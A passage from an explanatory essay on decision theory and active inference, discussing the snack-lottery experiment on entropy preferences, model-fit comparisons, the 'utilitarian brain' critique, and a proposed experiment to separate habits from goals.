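A person who fits the first description thinks rain is more likely than sun, while one who fits the second thinks sun is more likely but minds rain more. Both would rank all propositions in the same order. Moving from the first description to the second raises the probability of whatever the person wants. The discussion of *probability is real and value is complex*, a forum post on Jeffrey's theory, suggests calling the result a "rosy probability measure". We therefore can't tell from this kind of preference whether someone forecasts honestly or wishfully, which is the difference that matters for versions of active inference that put preferences inside the agent's model of the world.

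The problem disappears if desirability is unbounded both above and below, because any $c$ other than zero would then give some proposition a negative probability, so only one probability function fits. Another remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to James Joyce, is to add the person's judgements about which propositions are more likely. An experimenter can collect these judgements by asking for forecasts as well as choices. Stating the odds can also avoid much of the difficulty, if people believe them.

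### The snack lottery

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, told people the odds and tested whether they like a spread of possible outcomes. Twenty hungry students rated 18 snacks, and the researchers used the six in the middle of each student's ranking. In each of 300 trials, the student chose between two lotteries, each offering one to four different snacks with equal probability. The researchers later played out one of the chosen lotteries for a real snack.

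In half the trials, the lotteries had similar expected utilities but different numbers of snacks, and so different entropies. Someone who only maximises expected utility should be nearly indifferent in these trials, whereas the divergence objective favours the lottery with more snacks.

A regression on each student's choices included expected utility, the variance of the utilities, and entropy. All 20 students favoured higher expected utility. Entropy had a significant positive effect for 14 of them, a significant negative effect for three, and no clear effect for the other three.

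Schwartenbeck and colleagues then fitted two models of choice that differed only in whether they included the entropy term. They fitted each model twice, estimating each student's preferences from the choices both times, but estimating the student's precision in one version and fixing it in the other. The table gives the total score on the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Scores closer to zero are better here.

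| | Divergence objective | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Precision estimated for each student | −4,680.1 | −4,956.6 |
| Precision fixed | −5,171.4 | −5,166.9 |

With estimated precision, the entropy model leads by 276.5 points, but a single student accounts for 181.5 of them. The lead doesn't depend entirely on that student, since the model fitted 15 of the 20 students better, two of them by less than a point. On the usual definition of the criterion, the entropy model gave the students' actual choices a probability about 2 per cent higher, on average, than the expected-utility model did. This is a small improvement per choice, but it adds up over 6,000 choices. With fixed precision, the expected-utility model is slightly ahead.

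The researchers also picked out trials in which the fitted entropy model predicted at least a 70 per cent chance that students would choose one lottery and the fitted expected-utility model predicted at most 55 per cent. Students chose that lottery 75 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence for the entropy model than it seems, because the researchers had fitted both models to the same choices.

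The finding is also awkward for later versions of active inference. As with the cook's unreliable stove, an agent that minimises expected free energy would choose like an expected-utility maximiser if it treated the draw as pure chance. It would favour longer lists only if it modelled the result of the draw as a hidden state.

### Whether a bonus would fit as well

The divergence objective amounts to expected utility plus $1/\lambda$ times the entropy, so a utility model with a bonus for spread would fit exactly as well. Once we match their inverse temperatures, the two models predict the same choice probabilities for every pair of lotteries. A utility model could also make the bonus negative, which would describe the three students who avoided spread. Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that utility theory can accommodate the effect, but say that their theory requires it, while utility theorists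 have to add it ad hoc. This requirement makes their theory easier to test, but the choices of those three students don't fit it.

Random choice alone is a less likely explanation. The expected-utility model already included randomness, and ordinary errors would split choices evenly between equally good lotteries instead of consistently favouring the longer one. A systematic mistake could produce that pattern, for example if students judged each lottery mainly by its best snack. Entropy also always rose with the number of snacks, so students may have simply liked seeing more items.

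In a second experiment, 19 students chose between sets of colours and then saw one colour from the chosen set. They again tended to prefer larger sets. Schwartenbeck and colleagues say that this preference lies outside classical utility theory because the colours had no explicit value. But an economist can assign a utility to seeing a colour, or to not knowing which one will appear. The experiment therefore makes a preference for variety more plausible, but it doesn't show that utility theory can't account for that preference.

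### Cases that seem to need a separate utility

Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023), in *The utilitarian brain*, argue from examples that no theory can explain decisions by prediction error and uncertainty alone. Most people who take a routine cancer test are healthy, but doctors still prefer tests that rarely miss a cancer, because a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed cancer, which can kill. People also fight for political causes they expect to lose, and students revise for exams they expect to fail.

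Their third type is the bandit task, in which someone chooses repeatedly between options and learns about each by trying it. For example, a diner can return to a decent restaurant or try a new one that is equally likely to be great or terrible. Returning keeps prediction error low, while trying the new restaurant provides more information. Hemmatian and colleagues argue that the diner can't decide between the two without knowing how much she values good food.

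These are strong objections to treating the most expected outcome as the most wanted one. They don't apply to an agent with a separate preference distribution, and Hemmatian and colleagues explicitly exempt such models. Suppose a patient has a 1 per cent chance of cancer, and her preferences are 0.51 for being healthy without further tests, 0.49 for having the tests, and one in a million for a missed cancer. The divergence from these preferences is 0.749 nats if she skips the tests and 0.713 if she has them. She chooses the lower divergence and has the tests, although she probably doesn't have cancer.

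They propose a model with two factors, which we can write as

$$V(a) = w_U\big(\mathbb{E}[U(o)] - U_0\big) - w_D\,D_{KL}\big(Q(o \mid a)\,\|\,Q(o)\big)$$

Here $U_0$ is the utility of the status quo, $Q(o)$ is what the agent expects before acting, and the weights $w_U$ and $w_D$ can change with the situation. The second term resembles the information cost but applies to outcomes. Its effect depends on $Q(o)$. If the diner nearly always eats at the familiar restaurant, $Q(o)$ is already close to the outcomes there and the penalty is small. But she might expect only a 10 per cent chance of a full stomach before acting. The familiar restaurant, which fills her 95 per cent of the time, then has a penalty of 1.99 nats, and a new one that fills her half the time has a penalty of 0.51 nats.

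Hemmatian and colleagues report no experiment and leave estimating the weights to later work. If researchers can choose new weights for every situation, the model can describe almost any balance between the two factors. Stony Brook University's listing for *The utilitarian brain* shows one Scopus citation, so the proposal seems to have drawn little response. Supporters of active inference had already given the most relevant answer, which is that their standard models represent desires as a preference distribution.

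### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Seth and colleagues say that researchers can distinguish between free-energy formulas by experiment. In some areas this work has barely begun. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends active inference as a model of how people play against each other, but leaves fitting it to behaviour for future research.

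A useful experiment would vary payoffs, defaults, time and outcome spread independently. It could begin with choices between single snacks, which have no entropy, to measure how strongly each person prefers one snack to another. It could then offer lotteries, some with unequal odds. A lottery over four snacks with chances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent has an entropy of 0.17 nats, while a lottery over two equally likely snacks has 0.69. If the snacks are equally attractive, someone who values entropy should choose the lottery with two snacks, and someone who likes long lists should choose the one with four.

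To create defaults, the experimenter could train one group to press the left button and another to press the right, then assign the prizes to buttons at random. Information-theoretic bounded rationality predicts that less time will lower the inverse temperature and move choices towards the trained button. To illustrate why this helps, the table gives the probability that the commuter takes the train under the two explanations that fitted her choices equally well at $\alpha = 2$.

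| Explanation | α = 1 (less time) | α = 2 | α = 4 (more time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus habit, train better by 1 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| No habit, bus better by 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

This assumes that time changes only the inverse temperature, which the experimenter could check by comparing the two trained groups. If training changes only the default, the difference between the groups' log-odds should be the same at every time limit. If people have come to like the trained button for itself, the difference should grow as the time limit increases, because the inverse temperature multiplies utilities but not the default. An active inference agent with a separate prior over actions would behave the same way, so this comparison separates habits from goals but doesn't decide between the two theories.

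Varying payoffs and time together would test the entropy term. Suppose a person chooses between a sure snack and a lottery over four equally likely snacks. The lottery's expected utility is 1 lower, there is no habit, and precision and $\lambda$ both start at 1. The table shows how often the person would choose the lottery.

| Account | At first | Precision doubled | Utility difference doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
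| Expected utility with random choice, or with an information cost | 27% | 12% | 12% |
| Divergence objective, or utility with a bonus for spread | 60% | 68% | 35% |

In the first row, more time and larger payoffs have the same effect. In the second row, more time makes the lottery more popular and larger payoffs make it less popular, because precision multiplies the entropy term but payoffs don't.

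Choices between these lotteries cannot distinguish the two accounts in the second row, because both are the same formula, but a second task might. Under the divergence objective, precision alone sets the weight on entropy, so a weight measured with snacks should also predict choices between sets of colours if the person's precision stays the same. A utility theorist could allow a different entropy bonus for snacks and for colours.
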